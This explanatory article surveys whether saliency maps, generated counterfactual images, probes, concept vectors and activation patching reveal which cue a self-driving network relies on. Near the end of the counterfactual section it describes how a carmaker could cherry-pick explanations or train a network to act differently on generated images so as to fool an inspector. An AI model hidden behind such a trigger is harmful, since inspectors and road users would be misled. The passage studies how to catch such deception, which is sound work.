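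Researchers replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting each activation pattern in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random.

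Integrated gradients fell in between. In a picture of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the ranking of pixels by signed score was unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the formula, which multiplies the slope by the input and so reproduces parts of the picture in the map.

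Their second test shuffled the labels of the training images. A network can memorise random labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation maps for a handwritten 0 changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit and looked plausible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

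*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed the sanity check. This is a fair defence of using the maps to choose between objects in different places, but it does not help separate two properties of one lamp, such as its colour and position.

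### Cues that nobody has named

Passing such a test shows only that a map depends somehow on the weights. The engineers need to know whether the map would reveal a cue they had not suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on an artificial cue: a hospital tag on the X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images of other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class paired with the cue. Networks trained to rely on the cue switched more than 85% of the time, and normal networks less than 10%.

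They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and they read 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for tagged images, where SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image:

| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
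|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it, so an engineer could have learned very little from a bright tag about whether the network used it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the network that ignored it.

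On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reliably reveal an unknown cue. They class the lower figures as weak similarity, so the maps did differ, but an engineer normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

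The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a spurious cue, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. People who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, which a different kind of method computes from the network's activations.

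*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues.

Later studies also report different results for images without the cue. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, a network learns to answer "automobile" whenever there is a white square in the corner. On marked images, the highest point of the map fell on that corner 96% of the time for gradient saliency and 100% for Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, the figures were 56% and 92%, so Grad-CAM usually highlighted the place where the square would have been. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that recognised sheep by a coloured patch and mistook sheep without it for cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map did not reveal the patch. The paper then searched the training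 set for the images that had most influenced the decision, and the patch stood out in those images. The textbook's square was always in the same corner, which may have made that location easier to find.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The tag on the normal network's maps suggests that a map can highlight something just because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so that it helped to predict the answer. In a second version, the watermark was on half of each and didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five splits of the data.

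The networks from the first version had learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The first-version networks scored 0.92 when the watermark was distributed as in training, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The second-version networks scored about 0.89 on both tests.

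A method that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, by dividing the average score in the watermarked area by the average score over the whole picture. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while what the watermark had meant in training explained at most 3%. The score maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. When the researchers reversed the coding of the pixels so that bright areas had small numbers, the watermarks scored much lower.

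One of the best-known successes of attribution is the 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues, who used the same method and settings, suggest that such findings should be re-examined. The method may have highlighted the watermark because it was easy to see, even though the network did also rely on it.

A lit traffic lamp is a bright disc in a dark housing and one of the most conspicuous things on a street, so maps from these methods might highlight it even if the car was braking for the vehicle in front. Clark and colleagues' five methods did not include occlusion. Brailovsky's result is less open to this problem because the network's answer changed when he covered the lights.

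### What a score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that better engineering will not fix some of these failures. The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often count in their favour.

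Even when the input has only one feature, that feature can get the same score in networks that respond to it differently. Let b be the brightness of a lamp, with b = 1 in the photograph and b = 0 as the baseline, and let S(b) be the network's output. Completeness requires the lamp's score to be S(1) − S(0). In one network, the output equals b. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at b = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at b = 1. In a third, it rises from 0 to 1 at b = 0.5 and stays there. The score is 1 in all three, but dimming the lamp slightly from b = 1 lowers the first network's output, raises the second's and leaves the third's unchanged.

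By the general theorem, this can happen for any score and any behaviour near the photograph, provided the network's output can vary freely elsewhere, as it can in ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose an engineer uses the score to decide whether the output depends on a feature. Let p be the chance that the engineer correctly answers "yes" and q the chance of correctly answering "no", each taken for the network where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based only on a complete and linear score can guarantee a higher sum.

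Trained networks may behave better than the worst case, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of numerical tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The features in the image experiments were single pixels, though, and how a small change to one pixel affects the output is a much finer question than whether a whole lamp matters.

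The theorem does not apply to occlusion because occlusion is not complete. In Brailovsky's second photograph, covering either green light alone lowered the network's output by less than 0.1 percentage points, while covering both lowered it by almost 100.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. For the traffic light, that would mean one score for colour and position together. This score would be correct under all four rules, so it would not distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues also mention earlier findings that SHAP can give large scores to irrelevant features when it fills in missing features from the present ones, as it did for position under the colour rule.

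They propose running the network many times on altered inputs. For ten pixels of a watermark, if the network's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a given sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Engineers who already suspect colour and position need far fewer runs, because they can test the two conflict inputs directly.

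### Attention in a steering network

Some networks produce a map as part of their normal operation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from camera images, using about 16 hours of driving from three sources. Its first layers turn each image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations with 64 numbers at each. An attention mechanism then gives each location a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies the numbers at each location by that location's weight before it computes the steering angle, so a location with a weight near zero contributes little to that computation.

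Adding attention barely affected accuracy. On one dataset, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on the settings, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it. The attention weights were often high on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead.

However, high attention weight was a poor guide to what influenced the steering prediction. Kim and Canny point out that an attention network has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, and that later layers may then make no use of it. They therefore added a step called causal filtering, in which a program groups the areas of high attention into blobs, blacks out one blob at a time in the camera image, and removes the blob from the map if the steering prediction doesn't get worse. This removed 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

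The filter is a form of occlusion, so it has the same problem as with the two green lights. If either of two blobs is enough for the right prediction, blacking out one at a time doesn't change the prediction, and the filter removes both. Some of the 62% may have been of this kind.

The study provides little evidence about stopping at signals, because the network only steers and Kim and Canny left out all frames in which the car was standing still. The lamps would also be hard to separate in a similar network for braking. Each location in the grid corresponds to a square of about 8 by 8 pixels in an image already reduced to 80 by 160, so a distant signal could fit inside a single square, and its colour and the order of its lamps would then share one weight.

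### Where attribution helps

Attribution works best as a way to find regions worth testing. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps to propose regions that might contain a shortcut, then masks those regions or suppresses them inside the network and checks whether performance changes. Kim and Canny's filter also starts with a map and then tests the regions it highlights. The map may highlight too much, but the test removes regions that make no difference.

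Some recent methods look for patterns across a whole dataset that a person looking at one map at a time would easily miss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their scores and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the scores within named segments, such as "road" or "sky", and reports that the resulting tables reveal shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. The driving engineers could do something similar with occlusion. If they sorted thousands of stops by the region that mattered most, they might find a few hundred where that region was the brake lights of the car in front.

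Attribution can also track the growing influence of a known shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0 and 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier at each of eleven rates. The paper's scores for real concepts in the picture fell along with accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. The falling scores show that the classifiers relied less on the real concepts, but don't identify what they relied on instead, and the block had a fixed position as well as a colour.

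When engineers already suspect a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise them to compute the scores on images that contain the cue, and for the answer the cue is supposed to favour. The maps from their normal networks often highlighted the tag too, so the engineers should then cover the cue and see whether the answer changes. This test can determine whether a car stops for the signal or for the traffic around it, as long as the engineers also cover combinations of regions.

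Finding the parking sign was similarly useful to Brailovsky. The heat map led him to one sign out of two, and anyone could then see that its colour, brightness or height above the road might have made it look like a traffic light. To find out which mattered, he would have had to change one of them and leave the rest of the sign as it was.

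## What generated counterfactual images show

Brailovsky would have had to choose a property of the parking sign and repaint it himself. A program can automatically search for a small, realistic change to an image that reverses the network's decision. The altered image is called a counterfactual explanation. For the imaginary car, it might show the same street with a green light in place of the red one.

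### The smallest change that reverses a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, someone who earns £30,000 a year fails to get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without knowing the model's weights.

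To find such a change, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's output and y′ the output that would mean a different decision. The program looks for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and d measures how far the new input is from the original. The number λ sets how much the first term counts, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The search is much like training, except that it changes the input instead of the weights.

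The result depends on how the program measures distance. Take the two-weight model with a weight of 0.7 for colour and 0.3 for position. At an ordinary red light, r, t and the output are all 1. Suppose the target is 0, the threshold between "stop" and "go". If the distance d is the sum of the squared changes, the nearest solution changes both inputs, to r = −0.21 and t = 0.48. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, only colour changes, to r = −0.43, because colour has the larger weight. Wachter and colleagues suggest a version of the second measure, which tends to leave most inputs unchanged and so gives explanations that people can follow.

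But a lamp with r = −0.43 is neither red nor green. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

If a lamp can likewise only be red or green, and only at the top or the bottom, these are the smallest changes that reverse the decision:

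| Rule | From "stop" at red on top | From "go" at green at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | colour | colour |
| Position | position | position |
| Either-cue | colour and position together | colour alone, or position alone |
| Both-cue | colour alone, or position alone | colour and position together |

The full list of counterfactual explanations for one red light would identify the rule. A single explanation might not, because "colour" is correct under both the colour rule and the both-cue rule. Wachter and colleagues warn that a property can matter to a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their example, one network scored all the students, but the explanations changed the race of the black students and not of the white students.

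### Why a search over pixels produces noise

When a driving network receives pixels, the smallest change that reverses its decision is usually invisible to people. The camera image described at the start has about 2.8 million numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 255, and the output changes by a millionth for every step in any of them. Shifting every number by one step, up or down, whichever moves the output towards "go", changes the output by about 2.8, which could easily reverse the decision. Repainting a lamp of 20 by 20 pixels would change it by only about 0.3, even if every number in the lamp changed by the full 255 steps. A real network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, but many tiny shifts can add up in the same way.

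Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that finding one is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, except that the two use different measures of distance. They suggested that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and thought counterfactuals would need more research before anyone could rely on them for photographs.

Later methods restrict the search to realistic images by using a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. If G is the generator, M the decision network and z₀ the code that reproduces the original photograph, the program looks for a new code z that minimises

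L(M(G(z)), y′) + λd(z₀, z)

where L measures how far the decision is from the target. In this version, λ sets how much the distance counts. Only z changes. A small step in z tends to alter something a person can see, such as the colour of a car, and the generator has little ability to produce the fine noise that fools the decision network.

### Repainting a street scene

In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to a classifier that decides whether a car can move forward or has to stop. The classifier had learned from 20,000 street scenes labelled with the permitted actions.

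STEEX first uses a segmentation network to make a map of the photograph, assigning every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then describes the appearance of each class with a separate code, so all the cars share one code and all the traffic lights share another. The generator rebuilds the picture from the map and the codes. Finally, the program adjusts the codes in 100 small steps to reverse the classifier's decision. The map stays fixed, so objects can change in appearance but cannot move.

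More than 99.5% of the resulting images changed the decision as intended. When the original decision was "stop", Jacob and colleagues found that the red light faded or a green one appeared, and the brake lights of the car ahead faded. The brake lights of a car in the next lane changed less, which they take as a sign that the classifier relies mostly on the car ahead. The generator could also have caused this difference, because both cars share a code and the search cannot adjust them separately.

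In the other direction, from "move forward" to "stop", green lights faded, brake lights came on and the texture of the road changed slightly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the road texture may be a spurious cue. None of the four rules would make the car stop at a signal with no lit lamp, but this classifier may require a green light to choose "move forward". An engineer who tested only the four rules would not have looked for that requirement. However, several things changed at once in these images, so the fading light may not have been enough by itself to change the decision.

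To separate such changes, Jacob and colleagues let the user choose which classes the program may alter. In one scene, the unrestricted search had turned the light green and switched off a stopped car's brake lights. When they allowed changes only to the traffic light, the decision still switched to "move forward", even though the stopped car blocked the way. They describe this as a potentially safety-critical problem. When they allowed changes only to buildings, green gleams on the façades could make the classifier output "move forward", and red gleams could make it output "stop".

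### Moving objects as well

Because STEEX keeps every object in place, it cannot show whether the distance to the next car matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction with a generator that builds a scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its place and shape (two coordinates, size, aspect ratio and angle) and a longer list for its style. The generator learned without labels to use particular blobs for particular things, such as a car on the right. If a blob's size falls below zero, its object disappears.

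The distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all the blobs, so the program tends to alter few objects. The user can let it change only places, only styles or both, and can limit it to chosen blobs. For "forward" and "stop" decisions, the unrestricted search showed that how far away the car in front was played a role. A search limited to style showed that the car's brake lights did too. In one scene, the classifier would have output "stop" if another vehicle with lit brake lights had been present, which Zemni and colleagues call unexpected.

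Before the program can edit a photograph, it has to reproduce it from blobs, and the copy is imperfect. The classifier gave the same decision for the copy as for the original in 91.3% of cases. In the rest, the copying had already changed the decision before the search for an explanation began.

### Do the images help people understand a model?

Zemni and colleagues tested this with two groups of 20 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning. The classifier judged whether a car could turn right. The researchers had deliberately trained it to be flawed, so that cars on the left of the road could also affect its answer.

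Each participant first studied 16 photographs with the classifier's decisions. One group also saw a counterfactual image for each. Both groups then guessed the classifier's decisions on 12 new photographs, without explanations. The classifier was right on half of the photographs in each set, so someone who judged perfectly whether a right turn was possible would have predicted only half of its answers. The researchers prepared five versions of the form to make the result depend less on the choice of photographs.

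| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual images | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 52.5% | 0% |

On average, the group with explanations predicted about 8.4 of the 12 decisions correctly, and the other group 6.3. If the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0028).

For the last column, participants described in their own words how the classifier behaved and whether they had noticed a problem, and the researchers counted those who used the word "left". This measure is crude because the count includes any mention of the left, whatever the person said about it, but many of the answers describe the flaw clearly. One participant asked whether the researchers had mirrored the training images without changing their labels. In the group without explanations, many people wrote about yellow lines instead.

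Seven of the 20 people who were given explanations did not mention the left side, and Zemni and colleagues conclude that some users can miss a flaw that is visible in the counterfactual images. The study had no group that saw saliency maps, so it does not show that counterfactual images work better than saliency maps. The flaw also suited OCTET, which can move a car on the left without changing anything on the right.

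### Edits guided by a saliency map, and edits to text

STEEX and OCTET let the user choose what to edit, and a smaller change somewhere else might have reversed the decision. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, use a saliency map to guide the edit instead. Their generator receives the photograph together with a Grad-CAM map s, which is high where the map marks a pixel as influential. During training, it pays a penalty of

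Σ |x − x′| × (1 − s)

summed over the pixels, so changes outside the highlighted areas are expensive. About 94% of its edits reversed the decision, compared with 55% for the generator design on which SAFE is based.

In one example, SAFE changed the decision from "stop" to "go" by removing the car in front. In another, a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle faded and a street sign became a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues infer that the decision network had learned to use relevant features. That inference is weak because the training penalty steers the edits towards whatever the map highlights. If the map misses a cue, the edit will probably miss it too. The second example also changes three things at once, so it doesn't show which of them the decision required.

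Other driving systems plan with a large language model that receives a written description of the scene. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change in the description's meaning that alters the plan. Words can't be changed in small steps, so the method searches among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. An unrestricted search of this kind typically produces incoherent text, much as a search over pixels produces noise, and *DRIV-EX* is designed to avoid this.

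Engineers can easily separate colour from position in text by writing "the top lamp is lit and it is green". But if the description contains only "the traffic light is red", the planner has no position to respond to, and the engineers would have to ask which cue the program that wrote the description had used.

### A generator that has learned where red belongs

The generators in STEEX, OCTET and SAFE all learned from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving images. Ordinary vertical signals in such images have the red lamp on top, so when the program pushes the code for traffic lights towards green, the generator will probably paint a lit green lamp at the bottom and a dark lamp at the top. The fixed map in STEEX would not prevent this, because it marks where the traffic light is but not which lamp is lit. This is an inference from how the generators work, since STEEX reports that green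 lights appear but does not discuss where in the housing they appear.

If the inference is right, the edited picture shows an ordinary green light. All four rules give "stop" for the original and "go" for the edited picture, so it would be a valid counterfactual explanation under each of them. Someone comparing the two pictures would notice the change from red to green and could easily conclude that the car decides by colour.

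OCTET can edit place and style separately, but only for whole blobs. It has only 40 blobs for a whole street, so a single lamp is unlikely to have its own. The style of a larger blob would then determine both the colour of the lit lamp and its place in the housing, so an edit labelled "style only" could change both.

The coloured gleams on the façades are better evidence. A patch of light on a wall has no dark lamps above or below it, so its position in a housing cannot explain why red favoured "stop" and green favoured "move forward". Colour apparently affected that classifier's decision, although the gleams may also have differed in brightness or height. Like any test of one cue alone, the gleams do not show what the classifier would do if a real signal had its green lamp on top.

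A more realistic generator would not solve the problem, because the better it reproduces ordinary streets, the less likely it is to produce a green lamp on top. Realism keeps the search away from meaningless noise, but also from conflict inputs like this one.

Image editors that follow written instructions offer more control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used one to change traffic lights and stop signs in the images given to a driving planner. They kept the planner's other inputs, the car's past motion and its intended route, the same, so any difference in the network's response had to come from the image. An object detector identified what was in the scene, and another model wrote instructions that fit it. For example, it added pedestrians only where there was a crosswalk. Such instructions avoid absurd pictures, but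 they tend to keep cues in their usual combinations. For a conflict test, the engineers would have to ask for a green lamp on top and check that the editor had not moved it to the bottom.

### What an edit to one property would establish

If an editor changes the lit lamp from red to green and keeps its place, size and brightness the same, the result is one of the two conflict inputs. The earlier cautions about unfamiliar pictures and other scenes therefore still apply. If the car's decision changes from "stop" to "go", the lamp's colour was necessary for that stop. This is consistent with both the colour rule and the both-cue rule, and only the other conflict input, a red lamp at the bottom, would distinguish them.

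The engineers can check whether an edit changed only one property by subtracting the original picture from the edited one. If the generator rebuilds the whole scene, small differences will appear everywhere. Jacob and colleagues note that regions outside the chosen one can change slightly for this reason. Pasting the edited lamp into the original photograph would remove the differences outside the lamp.

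The engineers could also train the generator on signals with the lamps recoloured at random, so that it learned to paint either colour in either place. The search could then find all the entries in the table of smallest changes. But they would only do this if they already suspected that the network relied on position, and then they could make the two conflict images directly. A generator is more useful for finding cues that nobody suspected, such as the road texture and the façades.

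### Choosing a convenient explanation

A decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and whoever produces them can choose which to show. Changing only the distance measure can produce a different explanation. One of the law students in Wachter and colleagues' data had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, and the network predicted slightly better results than average. They asked what would have lowered the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they adjusted the distance for how much each number normally varies, the answer was 3.0 and 34. Both answers describe the same network, but the first makes earlier grades seem decisive, while the second makes the exam seem decisive.

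A carmaker could take advantage of this without faking anything. If its car followed the both-cue rule, it could publish a thousand pictures in which changing only the colour of a red light makes the car go. Together, the pictures would suggest the colour rule, even though the car would drive through a red light with the red lamp at the bottom. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here if someone other than the carmaker chose them.

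Limiting the search to one region has a similar effect. If the carmaker allowed changes only to traffic lights, every successful explanation would involve a traffic light, even if a gleam on a wall could also have reversed the decision.

A carmaker could also, in principle, deceive an inspector deliberately. Generated pictures often contain small flaws, and the carmaker could train its network to use colour when those flaws are present and position when they are not. The inspector might compare the network's decisions on photographs and on unedited copies made by the generator, but these would match on ordinary signals, where the red light is the top lamp. To catch the deception, the inspector would need an unedited photograph of a real signal with its lamps reversed.

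## What experiments on internal activations show

An inspector who has only the finished car can change what its camera receives and watch what the car does. The engineers who built it can also record every activation in the network for any image, and can overwrite some of these numbers and run the remaining layers on the changed values.

### Reading a cue from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as "red", from the activations of one layer. To train one, engineers run labelled images through the driving network and record the layer's activations a₁ to aₙ for each image. They then fit weights p₁ to pₙ and a constant c so that p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ + c is positive when the lit lamp is red and negative when it is green. The driving network's own weights don't change. If the probe does well on new images, the layer contains information about colour in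 a form that one weighted sum can extract. Hermann and Lampinen's linear formula for recovering colour and shape was a probe of this kind.

Suppose the engineers fit one probe for "red" and another for "top", both on ordinary footage. Every image labeled "red" is also labeled "top", so both training runs use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe, which would be very accurate under either name.

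Training the two probes on images with all four combinations of colour and place would separate them. The small layer from the discussion of weights passes on u = r + t and v = r − t, with r and t again +1 or −1. On ordinary signals v is always zero, so a probe for either property can use only u. With all four combinations, the probe for "red" becomes u + v = 2r, and the probe for "top" becomes u − v = 2t.

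These better probes still don't show which cue the car uses. The colour-rule car (0.5u + 0.5v) and the position-rule car (0.5u − 0.5v) share this layer, so any given image produces the same activations in it, and every probe gives the same result for both cars.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations can contain information that the model fails to use. They studied six small models that answer questions about pictures, one of them fine-tuned for driving. They used a driving simulator to produce sets of pictures that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. Probes could easily detect whether an object was present, from the middle of each model's vision component to its last layer. The direction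 a pedestrian or bicycle was facing was much harder to detect. In some cases, a probe recovered the right answer from the activations while the model answered wrongly.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole picture to save storage, which discards most information about where things are. They therefore repeated the spatial tests with the left and right parts kept separate. An engineer who relied on the averages alone could wrongly conclude that a network has no information about a lamp's position. The probes' accuracy also dropped quickly as the object got further from the camera.

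### Concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, adapted the probe to test whether a concept influences a network's output. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

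The next step uses the network's own later layers. Let h be the output for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations a, and let v_C be the concept vector. The slope

S = ∇h(a) · v_C

is how fast the "zebra" output rises when the activations move slightly in the "striped" direction. The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of pictures produces some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

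In the small layer with u and v, the result depends on which images the engineers use to find the vector for "red", with green lamps as the comparison:

| Images used | Vector for "red", as (u, v) | Slope in the colour-rule car | Slope in the position-rule car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four combinations | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |

With ordinary signals, where the red lamp is always on top, "red" appears to matter equally in both cars. With all four combinations of colour and position, the slope for "red" is zero in the car that ignores colour, which no probe could have shown.

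However, the score depends only on the sign of the slope. A car that computes 0.7r + 0.3t follows the colour rule at every signal, but its output rises with both cues, so "red" and "top" both score 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different score could reflect the size of the slope.

They also tested the method on networks with two competing cues. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. In one training set, the caption always agreed with the picture, just as a lamp's colour agrees with its position. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which cue it used. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, the cue they relied on depended on how many captions had been wrong in training. The concept scores closely matched these results. By contrast,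 50 people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Kim and colleagues could separate the cues because they built separate examples for the caption, with all the other pixels shuffled. Engineers would likewise need pictures of red lamps that aren't always on top, though the car need not have been trained on them.

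### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it for language models. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activations were enough to cause the shift. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

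For the car, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Run an image with a red lamp on top and record all activations.
2. Run the same scene with a green lamp on top.
3. Run the green image again, but replace the activations of one component with those from the red run, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

If the car goes in the second run and stops in the third, the copied component carries information about colour and the later layers use it. The image was the same in both runs and only the copied numbers differed, so the change in output must come from them. A probe can't establish that the later layers use the information, because the probe's weights are not part of the car's network.

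The pair of images has to suit the rule being tested. Under the position and either-cue rules, the car stops at both images, so there is no decision to flip. The first two runs already make up half of a conflict test, and patching also shows where in the network the colour information is.

To measure a partial effect, researchers compute a patch score. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the number that the car compares with its threshold:

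patch score = [m(patched) − m(green)] / [m(red) − m(green)]

The score is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the output of the red run. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that it can also fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the output the wrong way. In the layer with u and v, this happens easily:

| Run | u | v | Output, colour-rule car | Output, position-rule car |
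|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red on top | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green on top | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Green on top, u copied from red | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Green on top, v copied from red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green on top, both copied | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the colour-rule car, copying either unit's value alone gives a patch score of 0.5 and leaves the output exactly on the threshold. The decision clearly flips only when both values are copied, because the layer stores colour across the two units. An engineer who tested one unit at a time could underestimate how much each contributes.

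More worryingly, the car in the last column ignores colour, yet copying v lowers its output from 1 to 0. Copying v leaves u and v both at zero, a state that no lamp produces and that represents neither a colour nor a position. Changing a single number can therefore affect the decision in a way that no change of colour would.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with other checks, including control patches of unrelated activations. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes a control in its study of a network that navigates a taxi through a street map. The researchers found a direction in the activations for each intersection, then subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual location and added the direction for another intersection. The network chose the right move for the new location in 93.0% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8.0% when the researchers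 used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit. The 93.0% result would be less convincing if random edits had worked nearly as well.

Researchers often use a probe first and then an intervention. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) cites a 2024 study that did this with the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Using probes, the researchers could read the best move several turns ahead from the network's activations. Patching then showed that the network's choice depended on this information only in some positions.

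### An agent that detects coins

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied the activations of an agent that had become good at CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents later ran past the coin. They combined the channels of one layer into a small number of features and named each one after the image patches that activated it most, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then used attribution to show how each feature affected the agent's estimate of its future reward.

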